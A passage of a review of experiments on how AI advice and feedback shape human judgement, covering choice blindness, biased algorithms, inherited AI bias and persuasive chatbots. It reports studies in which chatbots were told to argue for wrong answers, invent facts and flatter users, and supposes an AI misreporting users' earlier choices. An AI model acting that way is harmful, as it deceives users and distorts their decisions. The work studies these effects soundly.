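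The badge was advice rather than feedback, and participants had almost nothing else to go on apart from a face they saw for two seconds. Because everybody received the personality report, the experiment cannot show whether the report made the badges more persuasive. It does show that a made-up recommendation influences choices when people know almost nothing about the options, whereas participants in the kidney task knew much more about the patients.

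### False reports of people's own answers

A record of someone's answers is harder for them to dispute than an assessment of their values, which is an interpretation. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly swap a person's answer for a different one, present it as the original, and see whether the person notices. The first such experiment used pairs of faces, and many people explained why they preferred a face they had not picked. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), the answers were moral opinions, and 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals.

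Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used the method on the streets of two Swedish cities shortly before the 2010 general election. People marked how they intended to vote and how far they agreed with 12 statements on which the two main coalitions were divided. Meanwhile, the experimenter filled in a second form that favoured the other side, then stuck it over their answers by sleight of hand. This changed an average of 6.8 answers per person. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers that the experimenter asked them to explain. When the experimenter added up the answers on the altered form, 92% accepted a total that put them on the opposite side.

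Their voting intentions then moved 15.9 millimetres towards that camp on a 100-millimetre scale, compared with 1.7 in a control group whose forms the experimenter had not altered. One in ten switched from one coalition to the other. Hall and colleagues count 48% of the participants as open to changing sides, but that figure is on the high side, because a quarter of those people were undecided both before and after the trick.

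The effect on votes may not hold in other countries. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the procedure in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Their participants were also less confident about the altered answers, even when they had not noticed the alteration. In the Swedish study, Hall and colleagues measured the change in voting intentions within minutes and then told people about the trick, so nobody knows how long it would have lasted.

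*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, with 140 and 232 people. Participants rated political statements on a tablet, which moved two of their ratings to the other side of the scale without their knowledge. Half of the participants only had to confirm each rating aloud, and the other half also had to explain it. People accepted about half of the altered ratings as their own. They rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later, and only then did the researchers tell them about the alterations.

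| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift after a few minutes, all altered ratings | 13 mm | 12 mm |
| Shift after a week, all altered ratings | 5 mm | 7 mm |

These figures are shifts towards the false rating on a 100-millimetre scale, compared with ratings that the tablet had not altered. About half of the effect remained after a week, even though people had spent that week among their usual friends and news. The effect may not last as long for preferences between faces. Strandberg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which false feedback changed these preferences at first but not a week later.

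The larger numbers emphasised in the paper cover only the ratings that people had accepted. After a week, these had shifted by about 10 millimetres for people who had only confirmed them and 20 for those who had explained them. But people decided for themselves which ratings to accept, and they tended to accept the false ones where they had initially been less confident. The same problem arose with the people who agreed or disagreed with their kidney assessment. It also affects the claim that explaining a false answer makes its effect last, because people who had to explain their answers corrected more of the false ones, about 55% against 45%, so the accepted answers in the two groups are not quite comparable. Across all the altered ratings, explaining added only about 3 millimetres to the shift, which could easily be chance.

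The tablet always reversed what the person had said, so this feedback was not random, but it did not come from anyone's judgement either. People had good reason to trust what looked like their own answers, and Strandberg and colleagues do not consider them irrational for doing so. A person who remembers agreeing with a policy and then sees a record of having disagreed might sensibly settle on a view somewhere in between. An AI that misreported a user's earlier choices might have a similar effect, and it could well be stronger than the effect of a general remark about the user's values.

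People can miss such a misreport even when their answer concerns a text they have just read. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared pairs of chatbot answers and chose the better one. On some trials, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, with a request to justify it. They did not object in 91% of these trials. Wu did not measure whether this affected their later choices.

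### Contradictory moral advice from ChatGPT

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, depending on the wording of the question. The researchers then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of six such answers, followed by one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one version, the participant could switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it would kill one person instead of five. In the other, the participant could save the five only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path.

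In both versions, people who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to approve of it. In the bridge version, the majority sided with whichever advice they had read. Participants who believed the text came from a human moral advisor reacted much like those who knew it came from ChatGPT, although advice attributed to a human may have had a slightly stronger effect in the bridge version (p = 0.054). Afterwards, 80% said they would have judged the same way without the advice. But the judgements people said they would have made on their own also varied with the advice they had read, so many had evidently underestimated its influence.

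This result was easier to get than Chan and colleagues', although it looks much stronger. The text was advice on the very question people were about to answer. It also contained arguments, and changing one's mind because of an argument is not necessarily suggestion. Krügel and colleagues had no group without advice, so they could not tell whether the arguments for the sacrifice or those against it had the larger effect.

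The researchers also analysed only the 767 people, 41% of participants, who could later recall both the advice and its source. They had planned this in advance, and it makes sense for studying people who took the advice in. But people who remember advice are probably more likely to have followed it, so the effect on everyone who saw the text may well be smaller.

A follow-up by Ikeda (2024), *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, again found, in two studies with 1,925 people, that advice from ChatGPT had about as much influence as advice from an expert. Advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect. The ChatGPT of 2022 is long out of date, so we can infer little from its contradictions about how consistent newer models are. But the experiments showed that people can take a moral position from a chatbot and believe they had held it all along.

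### Predictions that people could not see

An AI's supposed prediction can change people's choices even if they don't know what it is. The experiments in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* adapt Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle about a choice that someone has already predicted. Box A contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing. Participants may take both boxes or only Box B. An AI has supposedly predicted their choice and put $3 in Box B only if it expected them to take Box B alone. The contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only Box B.

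In the first study, 41% of participants nevertheless took only Box B, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, with 601 people, 42% to 45% did so with the AI and 15% with a random generator. Neither study used real predictions. In the first, the "AI" always predicted that people would take only Box B, so everyone who did so received $3 when they could have had $4.

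Leaving the dollar behind can make sense to someone who treats their own choice as a sign of what the AI predicted. Even on that reasoning, taking only Box B pays better on average only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time, and participants in the second study put its accuracy at only about 62%. Those who took one box and those who took both had similar opinions of the AI. The paper concludes that the two groups differed in how they connected the prediction with their own choice, and it cites participants' written reasons as support. Ignorance about AI does not seem to explain why some people took only Box B, because those who knew more about AI were more likely to do so.

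Predictions by human experts also have this effect. In a third study, 303 people read about everyday situations with the same structure. In one, a company had already made its final decision about hiring them, based on a prediction of whether they would go to interviews elsewhere. Participants gave up the free extra option, such as the other interview, in 11% of cases with no prediction, 27% with an AI's prediction and 37% with a human expert's. Human experts had more influence than the AI in the kidney experiments too.

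These people were responding to the rules of the game and to their belief that something had predicted their choices. This differs from suggestion, because they did not know the AI's opinion and so could not follow it. The result still shows that the label "AI" alone can change a choice when real money is at stake.

A fourth study, with 201 people, came closer to feedback. Participants played five rounds and found out after each one what the AI had predicted and what they had won. When the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, fewer and fewer people took only Box B, and the predictions became more accurate. The paper compares this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that Box B was empty in every round, so people who took only that box won nothing, while those who took both won a dollar. They could have changed their choice for the money, regardless of what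 the AI predicted. Even so, 31% took only Box B in the last round, twice the share in the second study's random groups.

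## Experiments that vary the accuracy of the feedback

To look for learning as well as suggestion, researchers need to give people the same task with AIs of different accuracy. If people improve with an accurate AI and become more biased with a biased one, practice and effort probably don't explain the difference, since both should be about the same with either AI.

### Estimating moving dots

Glickman and Sharot compared three algorithms in their experiment on moving dots: the upward-biased and noisy ones described earlier, and an accurate one that always gave the true answer.

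On each trial, 100 white dots moved across the screen for one second, and participants estimated what percentage had moved from left to right. All 120 people first did 30 trials alone, as a baseline, and then 30 with each algorithm. Each trial with an algorithm had three steps:

1. The participant watched the dots, estimated the percentage and rated their own confidence.
2. The screen showed their estimate next to a question mark that stood for the AI's answer. They chose how much weight each should carry in a joint answer, without yet knowing what the AI's answer was.
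3. The AI's answer appeared for two seconds.

The results below cover only the first-step estimates. Average bias is the mean of the estimate minus the truth, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Average error is the mean size of those differences, ignoring direction. Both are in percentage points.

| | Average bias | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Alone (baseline) | 0.62 | 15.03 |
| With the accurate AI | 1.26 | 13.48 |
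| With the biased AI | 2.66 | 14.73 |
| With the noisy AI | 1.15 | 14.36 |

The only statistically reliable changes from baseline were a drop in error with the accurate AI and a rise in bias with the biased AI. The noisy AI had no reliable effect on either measure, as one would expect if its errors cancelled out. People were also more accurate with the accurate AI than with the noisy or biased one, so practice alone can't explain their improvement.

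Copying can't explain the results either. People gave their twelfth estimate before seeing the AI's twelfth answer, so they could only bring something general from the first eleven trials, such as the impression that their guesses were too low. But this does not mean that the dots looked different to them. A person who trusted the biased AI might have deliberately added a few points to every estimate, which would have produced the same results.

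In two follow-ups, 50 people worked with only the biased algorithm for five blocks, and another 50 with only the accurate one. The first group's bias averaged 5.03 points and grew by about one point per block. The second group's error fell by an average of 3.55 points, and the improvement grew by 0.84 points per block. No group did the five blocks without an AI, so some of that improvement may have come from practice. Practice is much less likely to explain the first group's bias, which kept growing in the AI's direction.

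### What the dots experiment leaves open

The effects in the main experiment were small, about 0.3 standard deviations. The biased AI was 25 points too high, and people moved about 2 points towards it. In the simple error-correction model, that implies a learning rate of about 0.006, rather than the 0.1 used in the earlier example. People evidently relied far more on what they saw than on the AI.

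Participants may also have carried habits from one algorithm to the next. They encountered the algorithms in one of three orders. The noisy AI always came either first or directly after the biased one, so any leftover bias would have tended to appear in the noisy block. The biased AI came either first or after the accurate one, so leftover accuracy could have hidden some of the harm the biased AI did. The follow-ups avoid this problem because their participants didn't switch algorithms.

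It is also unclear what people learned from the accurate AI. Of the 30 true percentages, 24 were between 28 and 72. Someone who ignored the dots and always answered 50 would have had an average error of 16 points, hardly worse than the participants' baseline of 15.03. People may have reduced their errors by learning that extreme answers were rarely right, without getting better at seeing the dots. They would then have learned something true about this task, but it would mislead them where extreme percentages were common.

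The accurate AI was right every time, so its results show only that people can learn from correct answers, as expected. The experiment also shows that people drift towards answers that err in one direction. It didn't test an AI that was mostly right, as most useful AI systems are, so we can't tell how accurate the feedback must be before people benefit.

At the end, participants rated how much each algorithm had influenced them on a seven-point scale, and they rated the accurate AI's influence about one point higher than the biased AI's. Glickman and Sharot calculate that the two had influenced people equally, but this can only be approximate because it compares a change in bias with a change in accuracy. The ratings of the noisy AI are better evidence that participants misjudged the AIs' influence. Participants did not reliably rate the biased AI as more influential than the noisy one, though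 only the biased one had measurably shifted their estimates.

### Judging faces, and the effect of the label "AI"

In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot let a bias develop from human answers rather than writing it into the algorithm as in the dots experiment. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people gave that answer 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new groups.

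The network became more biased than the people because their answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on the correct answers instead, it was 96% accurate. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. If nothing in a picture predicts the answer, the network matches the training data best by always giving the more common answer.

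A new group of 50 people did 150 trials alone and then 300 with the network. In each trial with the network, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. The network's answer was both advice on the faces they had just seen and feedback that might affect how they judged the next ones. People answered "more sad" on 49.9% of the trials they did alone. With the network, 56.3% of their first answers, given before they saw the network's, were "more sad", rising from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last. This percentage measures a shift in criterion, not a change in how well people could tell sad groups from happy ones.

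These people might have followed the network because of its answers or because they knew it was an AI. To separate these explanations, Glickman and Sharot tested three more groups of 50 people. Some participants saw the network's answers but believed they came from another person. Others saw human answers, which were "more sad" about 55% of the time, but believed they came from an AI.

| Real source | Stated source | Rise in "more sad" first answers (points above baseline) | How often people changed their answer when the source disagreed |
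|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 | 33% |
| AI | Person | 3.9 | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 | 32% |
| People | Person | 0.9 (not reliable) | 11% |

The last column depends mostly on the label. People gave way about twice as often when they believed they were disagreeing with an AI, and the actual source of the answers made little difference. The lasting shift in people's own first answers depended more on the actual source. Averaged over the labels, the network's answers produced a shift about 3.5 points larger than the human answers, while the "AI" label added about 2 points. The statistical evidence is also clearer for the source (p = 0.002) than for the label, whose effect only emerged over time (p = 0.026).

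So how often people switch to an AI's answer is a poor guide to how much the AI changes their later judgement. A label that persuades people to switch at the time may affect their later judgement less than consistent answers from a source that impresses them less. However, the network's answers were more biased than the human ones and probably also more consistent, and the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

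### True and false feedback on barely visible offsets

Long before AI was available, researchers used false feedback to study how people learn to see fine details. Their standard task shows two short lines, one above the other, and asks whether the lower one is slightly to the left or right. *Modeling trial by trial and block feedback in perceptual learning* (Liu, Dosher and Lu, 2014) describes a 1997 experiment in which Michael Herzog and Manfred Fahle compared seven kinds of feedback on this task. Participants did seven or eight blocks of 80 trials.

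| Feedback | Did people improve? |
|---|---|
| True, after every trial | Yes |
| True, after half of the trials | Yes |
| True score after each block | Yes |
| None | Not on average |
| False score of about 65% after each block | No |
| Random, after every trial | No |
| Reversed, after every trial | No (data from one person) |

Everyone had similar practice, but only the group with true feedback improved on average, as one would expect if the content of feedback teaches people something. Random feedback did no clear harm, though, because the group without feedback didn't improve on average either. Some people in the group without feedback improved as much as people with full feedback, and others got worse.

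The effect of block scores is harder to explain. A score of 70% doesn't tell someone which of their 80 answers were wrong, yet people who received true scores improved almost as much as those who had feedback on every trial. In a computer model that Liu and colleagues fitted to the data, the score helped by keeping "left" and "right" answers in balance. They also mention a later experiment by Shibata and colleagues in which falsely high scores helped people learn. Some of the benefit of a true score may therefore not depend on its accuracy.

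How much people need feedback also depends on how accurate they are without it. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people who were about 85% correct during training improved with or without feedback, while those who were about 65% correct improved only with it. People who are usually right can apparently use their own impressions as a guide. An experiment with an easy task could therefore find that feedback makes no difference, even if it would help on a harder task.

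In 1999, Herzog and Fahle gave people false feedback on one kind of trial. According to Liu, Dosher and Lu (2015), in *Augmented Hebbian reweighting accounts for accuracy and induced bias in perceptual learning*, the experiment used medium and large offsets to the left and right, and one tiny offset to the left that people could barely see. The feedback was true except on the tiny offset, where it gave "right" as the correct answer. People became more likely to answer "right" for every offset, including large ones that were plainly to the left. Their answers quickly shifted back when the researchers restored true feedback, but recovered less when the researchers switched the feedback off.

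In the same way, a program that wrongly reported fractures in only the most doubtful wrists might lead the medical student to report them in clearly healthy ones. *Dissecting the Roles of Supervised and Unsupervised Learning in Perceptual Discrimination Judgments* reports a similar effect in a different task. The manipulated feedback concerned only trials that people could not get right by looking or listening, but their criterion also shifted on trials that they could.

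A shift like this can differ from one kind of case to another. In a 2006 experiment that Liu and colleagues also modelled, false feedback taught people to favour "left" at one place on the screen and "right" at another. People can evidently have a separate criterion for each kind of case, which makes suggestion harder to recognise. Someone who leans towards "fracture" only for swollen wrists looks like someone who has learned a rule about swelling.

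### Whether the change lasts overnight

Aberg and Herzog (2012), in *Different types of feedback change decision criterion and sensitivity differently in perceptual learning*, used the same lopsided set of offsets with six groups. Some people had true or false feedback after every trial, some had scores after blocks of 7 or 84 trials, and one group had no feedback. Only feedback after every trial clearly moved the criterion. False feedback moved it towards "right", while true feedback moved it towards "left" because most of the offsets were to the left. A change in criterion therefore doesn't prove that the feedback was false.

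These shifts in criterion did not last until the next day, but changes in sensitivity did. If that holds for other tasks, testing people a day later would remove much of the effect of suggestion and leave more of what they had learned. Some harm would remain, because Aberg and Herzog also found that false feedback after every trial changed sensitivity, to the point where people might see a left offset as a right one.

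Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of biased feedback on performance in a Vernier discrimination task*, point out that these studies were very small, with five people in each condition for Herzog and Fahle and six for Aberg and Herzog. In their own first experiment, with 48 students in four groups of 12, false feedback again made people less accurate, and they recovered once it stopped. However, Yang and colleagues conclude that when easy and hard cases are clearly different, people learn to misjudge the specific cases that receive false feedback, rather than shifting all their answers. They also found that false scores after blocks of eight trials harmed performance, perhaps because participants had to estimate their own score first. It is still unclear how far the effect of one false verdict spreads to other cases.

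Larger experiments raise doubts about whether even accurate feedback improves sensitivity. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* reports two experiments with 518 people, about half of whom received feedback on every trial. Feedback reduced their bias towards one answer but did not change their sensitivity, even after seven days of training. Perhaps people could learn the task without feedback, as in the training at 85% correct. In any case, an improvement with accurate feedback can come entirely from a change in people's criterion.

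### Errors that remain after the AI has gone

The dots and faces experiments didn't test people after the AI was removed, and Glickman and Sharot say more research is needed on how long the bias lasts. A third experiment in their paper did test people afterwards, but without giving them feedback. Fifty people looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. They picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing the pictures and 38% immediately afterwards. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, the figure stayed at about 28%.

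*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether an AI's specific mistakes would persist in people's later decisions. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue containing dark and light cells. For half the participants, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and for the other half, if most were light. Participants practised their rule first and found it easy. An AI then labelled each sample "positive" or "negative" while they were deciding. It mislabelled every sample with 40% dark and 60% light cells and labelled all the others correctly.

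The labels were advice, so people who made errors while the AI was on could simply have been copying them, and the later trials without the AI are more informative. In the second experiment, with 199 people, those who had the AI misclassified 35% of the 40/60 samples while it was on and 18% after it was turned off. People who never had it misclassified 5% to 6% throughout. In the third experiment, with 197 people, the error rate was 37% with the AI and 33% after it was turned off, which the researchers did not find to be a reliable drop.

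People also applied the error to samples the AI had never labelled. Five of the unaided samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so neither answer was right. In the second experiment, people who had worked with the AI gave the answer that matched its bias for 2.9 of these five samples, compared with 2.2 among people who had not. In the third experiment, the figures were 3.7 and 2.7. The people who had worked with the AI made almost no errors on samples with a clear majority of dark or light cells. Some of them seem to have moved the boundary between positive and negative just far enough to fit the AI's mistakes.

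It is less certain whether they had learned a false rule. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may instead have stopped examining the samples closely and taken time to resume after the AI was turned off. That would explain why errors halved in the second experiment, but it fits less well with the third, where errors hardly fell. It also doesn't easily explain the answers on the evenly mixed samples, since careless people should have chosen each answer equally often.

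Practising alone first did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. In the third experiment, the group that began with 40 trials without the AI misclassified 7% of the 40/60 samples in those trials, then 37% once the AI was on. About 81% of participants in that experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes, so the bias was not well hidden.

People took the unaided test immediately after the AI was turned off. If the criterion resets overnight, as in Aberg and Herzog, these errors might have disappeared by the next morning. The experiments also did not include an accurate or noisy AI for comparison. People could already do the task almost perfectly, so they would have had little to learn from an accurate AI.

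In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the task but varied what participants were told about the AI's accuracy. In the first experiment, with 175 students, those who were told nothing about accuracy misclassified 19% of the critical samples after the AI was turned off, close to the 18% in the 2023 study. The rate was 13% among students who read that 80% of the AI's recommendations were correct and 7% among those who read that 20% were wrong, but the differences at that stage were not statistically reliable.

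A second experiment, with 198 people, tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Unaided errors averaged about 14% with the warning and 28% without it, but the warning had no reliable effect on the evenly mixed samples. A third experiment added a group that never had the AI. People who had used the AI after a warning still made more errors than this group. Everyone with the AI in these experiments received equally biased labels, so the warnings changed how much the labels influenced people but not how accurate the labels were.

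### A poor assistant that also helped

An improvement with an accurate AI is weak evidence of learning if an inaccurate AI produces a similar improvement. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to answer six forecasting questions with access to a chatbot. One version followed the methods of very good forecasters. The researchers designed another to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events have happened). A control group had a less advanced model that gave no numerical predictions.

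Both stronger assistants made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group's. If the researchers had tested only the good assistant, they might have attributed the whole gain to its forecasting methods. The poor assistant may have helped because it was still a better forecaster than most people, or because discussing a question with a capable chatbot made people think harder about it. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the control group had a weaker model.

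People could consult the assistant until they gave their answer, so it was giving advice, and the scores don't show what anyone would have predicted alone. The accuracy of the advice may still have mattered. With one unusual question left out, people who used the good assistant outperformed the control group by 41%, and those who used the poor one did so by 29%. But Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned that analysis, and with only six questions, leaving one out can change the result considerably.

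## Experiments on whether people notice that an AI is wrong

A biased AI would do less harm if people noticed its errors and stopped relying on it, but participants in the dots experiment apparently did not notice. Several experiments have tested more directly whether people can tell a reliable AI from an unreliable one. Most of them used advice rather than feedback, but people who can't tell which AI's advice to believe probably can't tell which feedback to learn from either.

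### Helpful, mixed and unhelpful assistants

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, each with two possible answers. In the first experiment they got 49% right, about the same as guessing. Each person then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, spending up to five minutes on each, and answered them again.

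The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. Over the first four questions, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time and an "unhelpful" one never did. On the fifth question, every assistant argued against the participant's own answer, so the researchers could see how much an assistant's earlier record affected its influence. The table shows how often the chatbot persuaded participants on the fifth question.

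| Experiment | Did people see the right answer after each conversation? | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | No | 38% | | 48% |
| 4 (140 people) | Yes | 90% | 55% | |

In Experiment 2, the unhelpful assistant was as persuasive as the others, even though it had just been wrong four times in a row. When students saw the right answers, the success rates of the helpful and unhelpful assistants differed by 34 points (p = 0.005). The mixed assistant's success rate fell between the two but did not differ reliably from either.

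The first two experiments took place at different times, so their students may have differed. Experiment 3 is better evidence because it randomly assigned which students saw the right answers. Among students who saw them, the odds of giving in to the helpful assistant were about 12 times the odds of giving in to the unhelpful one. Among the other students, the unhelpful assistant was slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

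Experiment 3 also shows that an assistant's good record can lead people to accept its wrong answers. For the last question, the researchers picked one that the student had answered correctly and was most sure about, with an average confidence of 95%. Both assistants then argued for the wrong answer. Students who had seen the helpful assistant turn out right four times gave up their own correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% for students who never saw the right answers. They had good reason to trust the assistant, but they could not tell from its record that it was wrong this time.

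People seem to trust a chatbot until they see it fail. In Experiment 4, people sided with chatbots in 83% of the first disagreements, before the chatbots had any record, and with human advisers in 50%. Seeing the right answers clearly reduced people's trust in a chatbot that made mistakes. It is less certain whether a good record increased their trust, because the result depends on which early conversations the researchers use for comparison.

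### What people notice without the right answers

Students in Experiment 2 could resist some bad arguments. When an assistant disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, which they felt very sure about, the helpful assistant persuaded them 83% of the time and the unhelpful one 53%. Across all four experiments, the researchers estimate that a chatbot arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 points with people who were 90% confident in their own answer, but only about 1 point with people who were 50% confident. So people can resist some false claims about things they know, but when they are unsure, which is when they are most likely to ask for help, false claims persuade them almost as easily as true ones.

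The students rated the unhelpful assistant as wrong somewhat more often than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed it just as readily on the last question.

The design may understate how well people notice that an AI is wrong. Every assistant agreed with the student on exactly two of the first four questions, and the student was wrong about exactly two, so students could not judge an assistant's quality by how often it agreed with them. Someone who is usually right about a subject could become suspicious of an adviser who keeps contradicting them. The researchers also told the assistants to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to invent facts, which an ordinary assistant's developers would not do.

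Much AI feedback on decisions is a verdict without a conversation, which was less persuasive in Experiment 3. A message that only gave the supposedly correct answer persuaded 17% of the students who saw it, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Flattery may explain part of the difference. Across the experiments, chatbots that flattered people in their first message were more likely to persuade them, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

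### An AI of unknown reliability

People might learn how reliable an AI is from long experience with it, even if nobody tells them the right answers. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces. For each face, participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21. They then saw an AI's prediction, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. They did not find out anyone's real age.

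Participants' accuracy showed no reliable trend over the 160 rounds, and neither did their responses to the AI. They responded in much the same way whether the AI was right or wrong about a face. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. By that measure, participants were right 62% of the time before seeing the AI's opinion and 66% afterwards, while the AI was right 76% of the time. They probably improved because the AI was usually right, rather than because they could pick out its good advice.

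The researchers told about half of the participants how accurate the AI was, but these participants ended up no more accurate than the others. When asked afterwards, the informed participants estimated the AI's accuracy at 68% on average, and the uninformed estimated it at 67%. The uninformed group's average was close to the truth, but a typical person in that group was off by about 18 points.

On average, people moved most when the AI contradicted a strong belief. Those who had given a face at most a 10% chance of being over 21 went from an average of 2.5% to 32% when the AI disagreed, while those just below 50% moved by only about 8 points. Under Bayes' rule, the people near 50% should have moved more. The AI said "over 21" for about 83% of the older faces and 30% of the younger ones, so that answer should multiply the odds that a face is over 21 by 2.75. This would take someone from 2.5%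 to about 7%, and someone from 45% to about 69%. The calculation assumes that people's first estimates were well founded and that the AI's mistakes were unrelated to theirs. If people who gave very low estimates were overconfident, a larger correction was partly justified.

Kovach and colleagues' averages could hide that some people came to rely on the AI more and others less. Everyone also had the same AI, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have recognised a worse one. In this task, trusting the AI too little was the bigger problem, since 91% of participants would have been more accurate if they had copied it. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes a similar result from two experiments with 89 people and seven artificial advisers of different quality. People adapted their use of the advice but gained less from it than they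 could have.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Someone who can't judge an AI's answer can still decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people do so in five experiments with 3,132 participants. All participants were asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and the chatbot almost always got them wrong. They randomly assigned which participants had access to the chatbot.

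In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. When no money depended on accuracy, people got 27.5% of the answers right without the chatbot and 9.2% with it. The chatbot's answers therefore replaced some correct ones that people would have given on their own. Confidence, which only one experiment measured, rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

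Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the chatbot cannot have been sensible because its answers were wrong, but participants didn't know they were wrong. Chatbots often answer trivia questions more accurately than people do, so repeating the chatbot's answer is reasonable when there is no penalty for a wrong one.

The experiments with money are harder to explain this way. Participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", so answering paid only if they had a better than even chance of being right. When reminded of these stakes before each question, people with the chatbot declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. They consulted it a little less, and their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. They would still have earned more by answering "I don't know" every time. The results were similar when the researchers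 displayed the chatbot's answer without waiting for anyone to ask.

The experiments had small stakes, questions from only one narrow subject, and no accurate chatbot for comparison. They show that people fail to notice confident errors about things they don't know, but not how often people would encounter such errors in normal use.

### Confidence that lasts after the AI has gone

An AI can also change how sure people are without changing how often they are right. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age and occupation. Participants answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI that showed its prediction and confidence, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and about 80% confident on average. People were right about 64% of the time without its help.

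While the AI was present, the gap between people's average confidence and the AI's shrank by 0.42 standard deviations. After it was gone, the gap was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start, although people had become no more accurate. By then, 194 of the 270 people were less confident than the AI but more confident than their own accuracy justified, so moving closer to the AI's confidence meant becoming more overconfident. At the start, more accurate people tended to be slightly more confident, but this link had disappeared by the end.

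Half of the participants found out after every question whether they had been right. The lasting change was 0.18 standard deviations in this group, which was not statistically reliable, and 0.41 in the other group. Seeing their own mistakes probably reminded people how often they were wrong, whatever confidence the AI expressed.

It is less clear that people were moving towards the AI's confidence in particular. Most began below it, so anything that made them more confident, including practice, would have brought them closer to it. Li and colleagues point out that some people who began above the AI's level became less confident, but people with unusually high scores on any measure tend to score closer to the average the next time. The experiment had no group that answered all 120 questions alone, and everyone saw an AI with the same average confidence. Giving some people an AI that was 60%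 confident and others one that was 90% confident would be a much better test.

### Does seeing the right answers help?

Knowing that an adviser has something to gain does not necessarily protect people from bad advice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two invented index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest.

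The results with helpful and unhelpful assistants suggest that people need to see the right answers. A broader case for this comes from a re-analysis of 74 studies. An earlier meta-analysis of the same studies found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, which reports the re-analysis, argues that this result is too pessimistic because so few of the studies let people learn. People working with an AI tended to do slightly better than the stronger of the two alone in the ten studies that showed them the right answers, and slightly worse in the others.

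The estimated difference between these groups of studies was 0.34 standard deviations (95% interval −0.01 to 0.69). It was larger where the AI also explained its answers, at 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94), but only four of the ten studies tested explanations, so the evidence for this result is very limited.

The studies also differed in many other ways, including their tasks, which ranged from screening baggage to predicting basketball games. Researchers may have chosen to show the right answers in tasks where people and AI already worked well together. The re-analysis checked 12 other features of the studies one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. These checks can't rule out differences that nobody recorded, and the paper calls for experiments that vary the opportunity to learn. Even a real improvement in joint performance would not show that people had become better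 at the task, since they might only have learned when to defer to the AI.

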